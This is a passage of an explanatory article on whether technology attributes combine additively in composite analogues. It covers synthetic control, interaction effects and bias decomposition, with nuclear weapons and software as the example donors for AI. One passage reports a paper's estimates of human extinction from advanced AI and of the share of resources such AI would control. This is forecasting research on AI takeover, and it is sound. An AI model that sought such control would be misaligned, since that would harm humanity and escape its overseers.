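# Whether technology attributes combine additively in a composite historical analogue

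## Composite analogues, attributes and interactions

A composite analogue is a weighted mix of past technologies, chosen to resemble a new one, whose combined history serves as the forecast. It is a form of forecasting by analogy, which relies on how similar things turned out and leaves aside how the new thing works. Forecasters use a mix when no single precedent fits. For example, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may turn out to be as destructive as nuclear weapons and as easy to copy as software, and neither precedent has both attributes.

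The reliability of a composite analogue depends on whether the attributes of technologies combine additively. Someone may know what great destructive power led to in one technology and what near-free copying led to in another, but it is disputed whether they can infer from this what the two would lead to together.

### Why mix precedents at all

Forecasting by analogy has had modest success. In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested a disciplined version of the method. Experts listed past cases that resembled a current conflict, rated how similar each one was, and matched the outcomes of those cases to possible outcomes of the current one. Across eight conflicts, 46% of the forecasts made this way were right, compared with 32% of those by unaided experts, who did little better than chance.

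Firms use the same idea for products they have not yet launched. In *DIRECTV* (2001), Frank Bass and his co-authors describe their 1992 forecast of satellite television subscriptions. They based some of their numbers on potential customers' stated intentions to buy and others on what they call "guessing by analogy", and the forecast came quite close to actual subscriptions between 1994 and 1999. In *The Bass Model*, Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn caution that the choice of analogue is critical and that most recorded analogues are products that succeeded, which biases forecasts towards success.

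Satellite television was a new product of a familiar kind, whereas AI has many distant analogues but no close one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history alone. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, and finds no perfect analogue.

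With that many candidates, forecasters tend to get stuck arguing over which one is right. Luke Muehlhauser's essay *Model Combination and Adjustment* discusses this stalemate under the name "reference class tennis". A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. Each forecaster insists on a favourite class, and if the disagreement lasts, they stop debating and keep their own. Muehlhauser proposes using several classes at once and weighting them by how relevant they seem.

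*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) combines several reference classes for AI that surpasses humans across the board. They include the arrival of unusually intelligent species, the power of governments and corporations, earlier inventions that looked threatening, and defects in consumer products. The paper gives less weight to the less credible classes, by intuition, and summarises the rest in several ways. The resulting starting estimates for human extinction from such AI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. This wide range is a reason for caution about the method. Combining classes avoids having to choose one precedent, but much of the disagreement over that choice returns as disagreement over how to weight them.

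### Donors, attributes, outcomes and weights

The past technologies combined in a composite analogue are called its donors. The term comes from synthetic control, a statistical method that uses a formula to choose each donor's weight. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) gives the basic reason for using more than one donor, which is that a combination often makes a better comparison than any single case. Two donors are enough to show how a composite works, and nuclear weapons and ordinary software are a convenient pair because they are so different.

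An attribute is a measured property of a technology. Two attributes matter for the pair of nuclear weapons and ordinary software. The first is the most damage that a single use can do, which is enormous for a nuclear weapon and small for an ordinary program such as a spreadsheet. The second is the resources needed to make a copy. Making another warhead takes fissile material and the industry to produce it, while copying a program takes a few seconds and some disk space.

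Advanced AI may score high on destructive power and, once built, on ease of copying. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists are hard to move across a border unnoticed, but that very little can stop an AI model from spreading after its developer openly releases it. Hatz reports the same point from the wider literature, which finds no direct nuclear parallel to the release of a trained model.

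The second attribute is more complicated, because only the later copies of a leading AI model are cheap. Building the first takes large numbers of scarce chips, and in that respect, as Klyman and Piliero acknowledge, AI is rather like the bomb, which takes enriched uranium or plutonium. A forecaster who recorded "cost" as a single attribute would conflate the cost of the first copy with that of later ones. The resulting composite would appear to match AI but differ from it in the respect that matters for its spread.

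Vermeer compares technologies on four attributes chosen with governance in mind. These are whether a technology poses security or safety risks, whether it has both civilian and military uses, whether the barriers to competing in its development are high, and whether it involves physical assets that someone could control. Nuclear technology has all four attributes, while encryption products have only the first two. Vermeer matches each possible kind of AI to the precedent with the most similar profile, rather than averaging across precedents. AI that is dangerous, expensive and physically controllable is matched with nuclear technology, and AI that is dangerous but accessible is matched with genetic engineering. A forecaster builds a composite when picking the nearest profile seems too crude.

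The outcome is the quantity that the forecaster wants to know, such as yearly harm, the number of holders or the speed of adoption. Outcomes are easy to confuse with attributes because people describe technologies by both. The small number of countries with nuclear weapons is an outcome, though "few countries have it" sounds like a property of the bomb. It could have gone otherwise. President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, as Vermeer recalls. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count nine nuclear-armed states, with an estimated 12,187 warheads between them in January 2026. The forecaster uses attributes to predict outcomes, so including "few holders" among a composite's inputs would assume part of the answer.

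The last component is the set of weights, which determine how much each donor counts. They are zero or more and sum to one, so the forecast lies within the range of the donors' histories. With weights of 0.7 on nuclear weapons and 0.3 on software, 70% of the forecast comes from the history of nuclear weapons and 30% from that of software. The forecaster can set the weights by judgement, as Freitas-Groff did, or choose them so that the mix matches the new technology's attributes as closely as possible. Marketing scholars face the same choice with ordinary products. Albers asks which product, or which "weighted set of analogous products", should stand in for a new one.

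### What an interaction is

Two attributes interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Kowall, Stang and Rathmann (2025), in *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies*, give the example of drink-driving. Driving and being drunk each carry a small risk of a traffic accident, but the risk rises dramatically when someone drives drunk. A researcher with accurate records only of sober drivers and drunk pedestrians would have a poor idea of that combined risk. A forecaster with separate histories of nuclear weapons and software may have a similarly poor idea of how a technology with attributes of both would turn out.

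The same paper uses invented figures to show how to measure an interaction. Suppose 4% of people develop a disease when neither of two factors is present, 8% when only factor A is, and 12% when only factor B is. Factor A adds 4 percentage points and factor B adds 8. If the effects are additive, people with both factors have a risk of 16%. If their actual risk is 20%, the factors reinforce each other, and the interaction is 4 points. If it is 13%, the factors partly cancel, and the interaction is minus 3 points.

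An interaction has a size and a direction, so saying only that two attributes interact is not very informative. A small interaction may be negligible compared with a forecast's other errors. Interactions can also be beneficial. Near-free copying could make a dangerous technology worse by giving more people access to it, but it could also spread the defences against that technology just as quickly.

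Correlation and interaction are often confused. Two attributes are correlated when they tend to occur together, or tend not to, across the cases studied. They interact when the relationship between one attribute and the outcome depends on the other. Correlation reflects which technologies exist and doesn't show how their attributes affect the outcome. The Analysis Factor's *The Difference Between Interaction and Association* gives an example of each without the other. Among teenagers, height and sex are correlated because boys are taller on average, but they don't interact in predicting weight, because an extra inch of height goes with the same extra weight in boys and girls. In the other example, a researcher randomly assigns people to a training course, so their earlier test scores are uncorrelated with who gets the training. Scores and training still interact, because the earlier scores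 predict later results well among the untrained and less well among the trained.

In the running example, destructive power and ease of copying are negatively correlated, because the destructive donor is hard to copy and the copyable donor does little direct damage. A forecaster can't infer from this correlation alone whether the two attributes would reinforce each other in a single technology. Their joint effect is also hard to study, because attributes that seldom occur together leave few historical cases of the combination that AI may have.

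### One outcome at a time

Whether two attributes interact depends on the outcome being forecast. Max Kuhn and Kjell Johnson include the outcome in their definition of interaction in the textbook chapter *Detecting Interaction Effects*, which uses a field of corn as its example. The field yields nothing with fertilizer but no water, some corn with water but no fertilizer, and the most with enough of both. Fertilizer therefore raises the yield a lot in a wet field and not at all in a dry one, which is a strong interaction. But if the farmer wants to forecast the bill for water and fertilizer instead of the harvest, there is no interaction, because the two costs simply add.

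Technology attributes can also combine additively, for example in their effects on adoption speed. In the model behind the satellite television forecast, as Lilien and colleagues describe it, the chance that a remaining customer adopts at a given moment is a constant plus a term that grows with the number of people who have already adopted. Cheap copying plausibly speeds adoption, since nobody has to wait for a factory, and destructive power plausibly slows it through caution and regulation. If the delay from caution is about the same whether copies are cheap or expensive, the two effects add, and a composite of nuclear weapons and software can ignore interactions when predicting adoption speed.

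Yearly harm looks different, because the effect of destructive power depends on how many people can get the technology, and that depends on what a copy costs. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and one reason may be that so few people control them. Doubling the power of a program that millions of people have would change the expected harm in a given year far more than doubling the power of a weapon in a guarded silo, because any one of those people might use the program.

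The number of holders is a third outcome, and it need not follow either pattern. Danger gives governments a motive to restrict a technology, but that motive has more effect when there is something physical to seize. Vermeer notes that efforts against nuclear proliferation concentrated on fissile material, weapons tests and delivery systems, all of which inspectors can monitor. American export controls on encryption probably limited its global spread, but motivated users still obtained it, and they were perhaps the people who most worried the security agencies.

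Even a forecaster who never mentions interactions has to forecast each outcome separately. Freitas-Groff estimated both the chance of extinction and the share of current human resources that advanced AI would control. The averages were between about 0.03% and 4% for extinction and between about 16% and 26% for control. The two estimates rest partly on different reference classes, because a history that is relevant to one outcome may have little relevance to the other. A composite's accuracy on adoption speed is therefore not evidence that it will predict yearly harm accurately.

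Opinion on additive mixing falls roughly into three camps. Defenders hold that a technology's attributes mostly act separately, so a sensible weighted mix of analogues is good enough. Critics reply that interactions make the mix unreliable in the cases that matter most. For example, a technology that is as destructive as nuclear weapons and can be copied almost for free, like software, may behave like neither. Others accept this criticism but think forecasters can solve the problem by choosing analogues and weights to match the combination of attributes as well as each attribute alone.

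## The case for a weighted average of past technologies

Defenders of additive mixing can point to synthetic control, the method that the term "donor" comes from. For about two decades economists have used it, most famously in a study of cigarettes, to estimate how a region would have fared without some event. They have also worked out when its weighted averages are accurate and what goes wrong when they aren't.

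### How synthetic control works

In 1988 California adopted Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. Smoking fell, but some of the fall might have happened anyway. To find out how much, Abadie and colleagues built a "synthetic California" out of other states.

They first listed characteristics of California that predict smoking: the price of cigarettes, income, the share of people aged 15 to 24, beer consumption, and cigarette sales in three earlier years. They collected the same figures for 38 states without a comparable tobacco programme. Next they searched for weights, all zero or more and summing to one, that made the weighted average of those states as close as possible to California on these characteristics. Characteristics that predict smoking well counted for more. Finally they applied the same weights to the 38 states'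 cigarette sales after 1988. By 2000, yearly sales in the real California were about 26 packs per person lower than in the synthetic one.

A forecaster building a composite analogue follows the same steps. AI corresponds to California, attributes such as destructive power to cigarette prices, and past technologies to the other states. Both methods estimate a history that nobody can observe, because California without the tax never existed and the future of AI hasn't happened yet.

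Good weights can make an average match its target much more closely. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) discusses a study of West Germany before reunification in 1990. West German output per person averaged about $15,800 a year in the 1980s. The plain average of 16 other industrialised countries was about $13,700, and Austria, the most similar single country, stood at about $14,800. A mix of 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands came within $7 of the West German figure. It also came very close on trade, schooling and investment.

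### The linear factor model

Matching attributes is useful only if a mix with the right attributes also has the right outcome. Abadie and colleagues give a model, called a linear factor model, in which it does. The outcome Y of donor j in year t is

Yⱼₜ = δₜ + θₜZⱼ + λₜμⱼ + εⱼₜ

Here δₜ is whatever affects every donor equally in year t. The vector Zⱼ contains donor j's measured characteristics, and θₜ is how much each of them matters that year. Similarly, μⱼ contains the donor's unmeasured characteristics, and λₜ is their effects that year. Finally, εⱼₜ is a random shock.

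For technologies with two measured attributes, θₜZⱼ is a certain amount of harm for each unit of destructive power, plus a certain amount for each unit of ease of copying. Each amount can change from year to year. No term multiplies one attribute by the other, so using the model means assuming that the measured attributes don't interact.

Under this model, averaging leaves δₜ unchanged because the weights sum to one. The weighted average has the same measured characteristics as the target, so that term also matches, and the random shocks average zero. Only the unmeasured characteristics could still differ, and the researcher can't match those directly.

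The solution is to use the target's own past. Abadie and colleagues had 19 years of Californian cigarette sales from before the policy. If a synthetic California closely follows the real one over all those years, the two probably have similar unmeasured characteristics, because otherwise random shocks would have had to offset the difference year after year. Abadie and colleagues prove that the possible bias shrinks as the earlier record gets longer relative to the size of the shocks. Abadie adds that this holds only when the fit is good, however long the record is.

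### Extrapolation bias and interpolation bias

Kellogg, Mogstad and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Matching and Synthetic Control to Tradeoff Biases From Extrapolation and Interpolation*, split the error of a weighted average into two parts. Let f(x) be the expected outcome for a technology with attributes x. The target has attributes x, donor j has attributes xⱼ and weight wⱼ, and the mix has attributes m, which is the weighted average of the xⱼ. Then

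f(x) − Σwⱼf(xⱼ) = [f(x) − f(m)] + [f(m) − Σwⱼf(xⱼ)]

The left side is the true outcome minus the forecast. The first bracket is the extrapolation bias, which arises because the mix's attributes differ from the target's. The second is the interpolation bias, which is the gap between the outcome of a single technology with the mix's attributes and the average outcome of the donors in the mix.

Synthetic control reduces the first bracket by bringing m close to x, but it does not reduce the second. Kellogg and colleagues show that ruling out interpolation bias requires the outcome to be a linear function of the characteristics over the range the cases cover. They call this "a restrictive functional form assumption about an unknown function".

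*Why Synthetic Control estimators are biased and what to do about it* (Engelbrektson, 2021) gives an example in which the outcome is the square of a single attribute. One donor has an attribute of 1 and an outcome of 1, and the other has an attribute of 3 and an outcome of 9. The target's attribute is 2, so its true outcome is 4. Equal weights reproduce the target's attribute exactly, but the average of the donors' outcomes is 5. The extrapolation bias is therefore zero and the interpolation bias is 4 − 5 = −1, which nobody could detect by comparing attributes.

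Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. Weights of 0.625 and 0.375 produce the right outcome of 4, but they give the mix an attribute of 1.75. The outcome is right only because two biases cancel, and a forecaster would need to know the answer in advance to choose weights that make them cancel.

This example involves curvature in one attribute, but an interaction between attributes causes the same kind of error. Suppose harm equals destructive power multiplied by ease of copying. One donor scores 1 on power and 3 on copying, and the other scores 3 and 1, so each has a harm of 3. An equal mix of the two matches a target that scores 2 on both attributes, but it gives a forecast of 3 when the target's actual harm is 4.

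The error depends heavily on how far apart the donors are. In Engelbrektson's example, donors at 1.9 and 2.1 would give a forecast of 4.01, which is close enough for almost any purpose. Abadie and colleagues therefore advise researchers who worry about interpolation bias to use only donors that resemble the target. A forecaster mixes nuclear weapons with software because nothing closer is available, and so can't follow that advice.

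### Why accept the risk of interpolation

The usual alternative to a weighted average is to rely on the nearest precedent, or a few of them, which also introduces errors. Kellogg and colleagues compared the two approaches on 13 Spanish regions. They pretended that an event had struck each region in 1970 and used the other regions to predict its output per person up to 1997. No such event had occurred, so any gap between the predicted and actual output was error. Synthetic control, which uses a weighted average, missed by an average of $289 per person a year, and matching to the most similar regions missed by $496. A blend of the two did slightly better than either, at $261. In this case, relying on the closest precedents caused larger errors than mixing distant ones, but the result may not carry over to technologies as different as warheads and spreadsheets, because regions of one country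 have far more in common.

Visible weights are another advantage. Anyone can see that synthetic West Germany is 42% Austria and object to it. Abadie himself objects that if reunification drew trade and investment away from Austria, then Austria's growth was too low for a fair comparison, and the study understated what reunification cost West Germany. Regression, the usual alternative, also implies a weight for each country, but researchers rarely calculate it. In the German case, the implied weights for Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain are negative, which is hard to interpret. If a composite is 70% nuclear weapons, a critic can change that weight and see how the forecast changes. The forecaster can also publish the weights before the outcome is known, which prevents anyone from adjusting them later to fit the result.

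Visible weights aren't necessarily well founded, though. *Graph-Regularized Synthetic Control for Stable Counterfactual Estimation under Donor Redundancy* (2026) points out that when many donors are similar, very different sets of weights can fit about equally well. Two forecasters could then match the same attributes and publish different forecasts.

Defenders also value that a weighted average can't leave the donors' range, whereas a straight line fitted to past technologies can predict absurd values, such as a negative number of holders, when the new technology is unlike them. This limit also means that a weighted average can't reproduce a target more extreme than every donor. *Synthetic Control* (2026) calls it the "usual case" that no mix can match the target exactly. But the mismatch is easy to measure, and Abadie and colleagues recommend dropping the method when the mismatch is large.

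### How much error a small departure from linearity causes

No one believes that outcomes are exactly linear, so defenders of the weighted average need it to tolerate small departures from linearity. Nazaret, Shi and Blei (2024), in *On the Misspecification of Linear Assumptions in Synthetic Controls*, prove that it does under certain conditions and conclude that "small misspecifications induce small errors".

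Their proof builds on *On the Assumptions of Synthetic Control Methods* (Shi et al., 2021), which explains why synthetic control works for states. The paper attributes the linearity to averaging over people. A state's cigarette sales per person are the average for each type of resident, multiplied by that type's share of the population and added up. Age and income can interact in any way to affect how much one person smokes, but the state's average is still linear in the population shares. A weighted average of states that matches California's population shares will therefore match its cigarette sales per person.

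Nazaret and colleagues show that when no mix has quite the right shares, the error is at most ℓ × W. W measures how different the target's population is from the mix's, and ℓ is the most that a person's expected outcome can change per unit of change in that person's characteristics. The guarantee requires data on every characteristic that matters. When they tested it on Colorado and Massachusetts, cigarette sales fell outside the calculated limits even before the policy date, which suggests that some relevant characteristics were missing.

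The result is less reassuring for technologies, because it assumes that each donor's outcome is an average over a large population. *Cautionary Tales on Synthetic Controls in Survival Analyses* (2023) raises this problem in medicine. A patient's survival can't be an average over smaller units, so averaging gives no reason to expect it to be linear.

A defender could reply that a technology's yearly harm is a sum over the people who hold it. But if AI gave ordinary users great destructive power, no mix of nuclear weapon holders and software holders would include such users, because nuclear weapons have few holders, all under tight control, and the many holders of software have little power. W would then be large, and the bound would permit a large error.

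Kellogg and colleagues give a simpler bound that applies directly to technologies. When the mix matches the target's attributes, the interpolation bias is at most the steepest rate at which the outcome changes with the attributes, multiplied by the weighted average distance between the donors and the target. In Engelbrektson's example, the steepest rate is 6 and the average distance is 1, so the bound is 6, well above the actual error of 1. The bound guarantees a small error only when the donors are close to the target or the outcome changes slowly with the attributes.

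### Adding donors and combining outside views

Spiess, Imbens and Venugopal (2023), in *Double and Single Descent in Causal Inference*, offer some support for the idea that many distant donors could compensate for a lack of close ones. They fitted synthetic Californias to data from 1984 to 1986, using every combination of up to 20 donor states, and then predicted smoking in 1987 and 1988, before the policy took effect. The average error fell steadily as the number of donors rose, even after some of the mixes fitted the first three years perfectly.

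A larger pool of donors can improve a forecast because a mix of many donors is itself a weighted average of mixes that each leave one donor out, and averaging lets errors cancel. Suppose the truth is 16 and two smaller mixes predict 10 and 20. Their errors are 6 and 4, but their average is 15, which is off by only 1. Cancellation on that scale takes luck, but the squared error of the average is never larger than the average of the squared errors. To show that a larger pool helps, Spiess and colleagues also assume that the fitted weights don't tend to favour the worse forecasts.

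They compare against smaller pools picked at random, and acknowledge that knowing which donors are suitable can still help. Abadie, however, warns that when the earlier record is short, extra donors make it easier to get a close fit by luck, especially if they differ greatly from the target in unmeasured ways. Past technologies look more like the donors he describes than like 20 American states.

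Forecasters, who call a prediction by analogy an outside view, also combine analogies. In *Model Combination and Adjustment*, Muehlhauser points out that Nate Silver combines several outside views to predict elections, and that the best political forecasters in Philip Tetlock's research tended to do the same. One benefit is protection against false precision. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the outside view, complained about a forecast that the next major growth mode would have a doubling time of between a month and a year. He thought that nobody could know so much, and that the forecaster got this range by relying on one favourite set of cases.

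Muehlhauser also allows a combined forecast to be adjusted afterwards. For example, someone might choose a restaurant by combining reviews with a friend's advice, then eat a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour. They should start from the combined forecast and adjust it for the fruit. A defender of composites can likewise start from the weighted average and adjust it for a known interaction between attributes.

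*Multitudinous outside views* recommends consulting several outside views. For AI, one forecaster might look at hyped technologies that had not yet attracted much investment, and another at the evolution of intelligence. In the comments, the essay's author, who has a strong record in forecasting tournaments, doubts that weights are "the right answer" but considers them better than nothing. The author would start with a model of what causes the outcome and use it to decide which past cases are relevant.

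This tradition supports composite analogues less than it might seem to, because averaging helps most when some forecasts are too high and others too low. If cheap copying multiplies the harm from destructive power, forecasts based on technologies that don't have both traits will tend to be too low. If the true harm is 16 and the forecasts are 10 and 12, the average is 11, and adding more forecasts that are too low won't raise it to 16.

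### The missing track record

The biggest loss in moving from regions to technologies is the record of earlier outcomes. Researchers knew how much Californians smoked in the 19 years before the policy, but a forecaster predicting the yearly harm from a technology that doesn't exist yet has no years of harm to match. Abadie and colleagues describe another model, in which each year's outcome depends on the previous year's and a single earlier year is enough, but the forecaster doesn't have that year either.

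Without a record, the forecaster can match only the attributes on the list. Two technologies might match on destructive power and ease of copying but differ in how secretive their makers are or how many hobbyists they attract. In California, a long match on past smoking made such hidden differences unlikely. The forecaster also has to judge which attributes matter most, whereas Abadie and colleagues could use past smoking to decide. Unless some mix matches every attribute exactly, the donor weights depend on that judgement.

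Donor technologies also have less in common than American states do. The states went through the same years, so a national trend affected all of them. The nuclear age began in 1945, and mass-market software came decades later. A forecaster has to line them up by age instead of by date, and the first ten years of one may be very different from the first ten years of the other. Engelbrektson notes that the method assumes the same relationship between characteristics and outcome in every donor and in the target. That is plausible for smoking in Nevada and California, but much less so for harm from nuclear weapons and software.

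An earlier record isn't a perfect safeguard either. In the Spanish test, synthetic Andalusia matched the real region's output to within about $3 per person before 1970, then missed by about $501 a year. Synthetic Galicia fit less closely before 1970, to within about $21, but then missed by $105. But researchers can use an earlier record to test the method before relying on it. Abadie describes a check in which researchers pretended that German reunification had happened in 1980. Synthetic West Germany still followed the real one closely through the 1980s, and the gap opened only around the true date.

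For some outcomes, a forecaster can do something similar. A new AI product has users from the day it launches, so its early adoption provides a short record to match, but yearly harm from rare catastrophes provides no such record. The remaining option is to copy the Spanish test by hiding one past technology at a time, predicting its history from the others using attributes alone, and comparing the forecast with what happened. Six technologies allow only six trials, and if none of the six was both hugely destructive and almost free to copy, even six accurate forecasts would be little evidence about a technology that is both.

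## Why averaging two technologies is not the same as adding their attributes

A weighted average of nuclear weapons and software would understate the harm from a technology with the attributes of both, even if those attributes did not interact. A defender of additive forecasting can correct this error by adding the attributes' effects instead of averaging the donor technologies' outcomes. Only the remaining error comes from interactions, so the objection that interactions make the mix unreliable conflates two separate problems.

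### Four invented technologies

An invented example separates the two faults. Let D be destructive power and C be ease of copying, each either 0 (low) or 1 (high). Suppose that yearly harm, in arbitrary units, is

harm = 10 + 20D + 30C + 40DC

The last term is the interaction, which is zero unless a technology has both attributes.

| Technology | D | C | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 10 |
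| Nuclear-like donor | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Software-like donor | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| Target | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The forecaster knows the harm from the baseline and the two donors, and wants to predict the harm from the target. The equal-weight average of the two donors is 35. The additive sum is 30 + 40 − 10 = 60, where subtracting the baseline's 10 avoids counting it twice, since both donors' figures include it.

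The average is therefore 65 too low. Averaging instead of adding causes 25 of that shortfall, and the interaction causes the other 40. Without the interaction term, the target's true harm would be 60, and the additive sum would be right. The average would still be 35, because neither donor's harm depends on the interaction. So finding that an average was far too low does not show that there is an interaction.

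Averaging two technologies falls short of adding their attributes because the average includes each attribute at half strength. Mixing a glass of salt water with a glass of sugar water makes water that is half as salty and half as sweet. Getting the full strength of both requires dissolving the salt and the sugar in the same glass.

### The target lies outside the donors' range

Changing the weights doesn't help. If the nuclear-like donor has a weight of 0.8, the mix scores 0.8 on destructive power and 0.2 on ease of copying. The two scores always add up to 1, while the target's add up to 2, and the forecast always stays between 30 and 40. Adding donors doesn't help either unless one of them is high on both attributes, and a forecaster with such a donor would have little need for a composite.

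*Synthetic Control* proves that when a target lies outside the donors' range, the closest mix always lies on a side of that range facing the target. In the example, that side is the line between the nuclear-like and software-like donors, so the baseline technology gets no weight even if the forecaster includes it in the pool.

The point on the line depends on how much each attribute counts. If they count equally, the donors get equal weights and the forecast is 35. If a mismatch on destructive power counts four times as much as one on copying, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and the forecast falls to 32. A forecaster who counts destructive power more heavily therefore predicts less harm, because the donor with that attribute did less harm than the other.

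Doudchenko and Imbens (2016), in *Balancing, Regression, Difference-In-Differences and Synthetic Control Methods*, point out the same weakness in the Californian smoking study. If the study had used the total number of cigarettes smoked instead of sales per person, a weighted average of other states might not have been plausible, because California has so many people. Dividing by population solves part of that problem, but a forecaster can't remove differences in destructive power or ease of copying this way.

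### What the additive sum costs

The additive sum puts a weight of 1 on the nuclear-like donor, 1 on the software-like donor and −1 on the baseline. These weights sum to one, as they would in a weighted average, but the negative weight allows the sum to match the target's scores exactly, which a weighted average can't do.

Economists use the same arithmetic in difference-in-differences. A classic study described by Doudchenko and Imbens compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, where the minimum wage changed, with restaurants in Pennsylvania, where it did not. To estimate what would have happened in New Jersey without the change, a researcher adds New Jersey's earlier figure to Pennsylvania's later one and subtracts Pennsylvania's earlier one. This works if the two states would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which means that place and time don't interact. Biologists who alter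 two genes in one cell also compare the result with the sum of the separate effects, as in *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (2026).

The negative weight removes the weighted average's protection against extrapolation, and the forecast of 60 is higher than the harm from any technology the forecaster has observed. The weight is also large compared with the negative weights in the regression for West Germany that Abadie criticises, where the most negative is −0.09, for Greece. Abadie also objects that regression matches the target's characteristics perfectly even when the comparison cases are nothing like the target. The same objection applies to the additive sum. Because it shows none of the mismatch that an average would, the forecaster can't tell from the match how far the sum has extrapolated.

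King and Zeng prove in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* that when two models fit the known cases about equally well, the maximum difference between their predictions for a new case grows in proportion to its distance from the known cases. In their example, a model estimates that an extra year of education raises annual income by $1,000. The same model implies that 50 extra years would raise it by $50,000, and nothing in the calculation shows that the question no longer makes sense.

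In the four-technology example, an additive formula and a multiplicative one both fit the three known outcomes perfectly, but the additive formula predicts 60 for the target and the multiplicative one predicts 120. King and Zeng consider it futile to look for a better model in this situation without better data, better theory or a different question. Anyone who defends the additive sum therefore needs a reason beyond these three outcomes to believe that the interaction is small.

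Refusing to extrapolate can also make a forecast worse. *The Augmented Synthetic Control Method* (2018) holds that when no weighted average fits well, "some degree of extrapolation is critical". Its method starts from the usual weighted average, estimates how much the remaining mismatch matters, and corrects for it. In the example, the mix falls short by 0.5 on each attribute, so the correction is half of 20 plus half of 30, or 25, and the forecast rises from 35 to 60. The method can also penalise large departures from the original weights. A forecaster who applied only half the correction would use weights of 0.75, 0.75 and −0.5 and predict 47.5.

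A negative weight can even make a forecast more accurate. Tian (2023), in *The Synthetic Control Method with Nonlinear Outcomes*, gives an example in which the target has an attribute of 5 and the donors have 1, 6 and 7. A weighted average can match the target only by including the distant donor at 1. Weights of 2 and −1 on the donors at 6 and 7 match it using only close donors. Both forecasts are exact when the outcome is a straight-line function of the attribute. When the function is an S-shaped curve, the forecast with the negative weight has an error of about 0.21, compared with about 0.50 for the weighted average. The example does little to support the additive sum, however, because the negative weight in that sum falls on the baseline, the technology least like the target.

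The additive sum is also noisier. If the errors in the recorded outcomes are independent and equal in size, the variance of a forecast is proportional to the sum of its squared weights. The squared weights add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the average and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for the additive sum, so the additive sum has six times the variance and a typical random error about 2.4 times as large. Errors that all the records share affect both forecasts equally. If every record understates harm by 5, both forecasts are too low by 5.

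Whether the additive sum's extra noise matters depends on how accurate the records are. With no interaction, the average is 25 too low and the additive sum has no bias. The average has the smaller expected squared error only if the typical error in each recorded outcome is more than about 16, which is over half of the nuclear-like donor's harm. With the interaction of 40, both forecasts are too low, and the threshold rises to about 32. Records of how many people adopted a product are surely more accurate than that, but estimates of the yearly harm from rare catastrophes may not be.

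### A target halfway on both attributes

The average does better when the target lies within the donors' range. Suppose the target scores 0.5 on destructive power and 0.5 on ease of copying. An equal mix of the two donors matches both scores exactly. The true harm is 10 + 10 + 15 + 10 = 45, but the average is still 35, so the forecast is 10 too low. This time the entire error comes from the interaction.

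There is a general formula for this error. Write the outcome as a + bD + cC + gDC, where g is the interaction coefficient, and let D̄ and C̄ be the weighted averages of the donors' attributes. If the mix matches the target, D̄ and C̄ are also the target's attributes, so

forecast = a + bD̄ + cC̄ + g × (weighted average of DC)

truth = a + bD̄ + cC̄ + g × D̄C̄

forecast − truth = g × (weighted average of DC − D̄C̄)

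The expression in brackets is the weighted covariance of the two attributes among the donors, which has the same sign as their correlation. In the example, neither donor has both attributes, so the weighted average of DC is 0. D̄C̄ is 0.25, so the covariance is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 and the error is 40 × (−0.25) = −10.

A matched average therefore has this error only if the attributes both interact and are correlated among the weighted donors. For nuclear weapons and software, the covariance is about as negative as it can be.

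Pollsters face the same problem when they weight respondents to resemble the electorate. A poll may have the right shares of graduates and women but too few female graduates. *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (2021) shows that the resulting bias depends on how strongly the characteristics interact and how badly the sample misrepresents each combination. Matching each characteristic separately, it notes, "implicitly assumes an additive functional form". Pollsters often find this good enough, because single characteristics usually matter more than combinations. A large part of the dispute is whether the same is true of technologies.

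Curved effects add a separate error. *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* (2021) points out that when a characteristic varies continuously, even its individual effect can be complicated. If the outcome contains the square of an attribute, the same derivation gives an error equal to the coefficient of the square times the weighted variance of that attribute. In Engelbrektson's example, the coefficient and the variance are both 1, so the error is 1. A variance is never negative, so an upward curve raises the average, while a harmful interaction between opposed attributes lowers it. The two errors can partly cancel, so a forecaster who finds only a small error when checking a composite against a known outcome might wrongly conclude that there was no interaction.

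The additive forecast for a target partway along each attribute puts a weight of D on the nuclear-like donor, C on the software-like donor and 1 − D − C on the baseline. When D + C is at most 1, no weight is negative, so the additive forecast is itself a weighted average. If the sum exceeds 1, the baseline's weight is negative and the two methods give different forecasts. The table shows this for targets with equal scores on both attributes, when the baseline is also available as a donor and the two attributes count equally.

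| Target's score on each attribute | True harm | Closest weighted average | Additive forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 25 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 35 | 35 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 35 | 47.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 35 | 60 |

Within the range of these donors, an interaction coefficient of 40 never causes an error of more than 10. At the far corner, where the target is fully destructive and fully copyable, the additive forecast is too low by the whole 40. The interaction objection is therefore four times as serious for that target as for one halfway along. The weighted average has an additional fault there that has nothing to do with interactions. (The two-part error formula divides the average's shortfall of 65 differently, into 55 of extrapolation bias and 10 of interpolation bias, because part of the interaction counts as extrapolation.)

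The additive view is therefore strongest when it sums the attributes' effects instead of averaging the technologies. The sum gives the same answer as the average where the average works, and only the sum gives each attribute its full effect when the target is more extreme than any mix of donors. Critics who argue that attributes interact should test that objection against the sum. A technology with two dangerous attributes would do more harm than the average of two technologies with one each even if the effects simply added, so that result doesn't show an interaction.

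### Choosing the baseline technology

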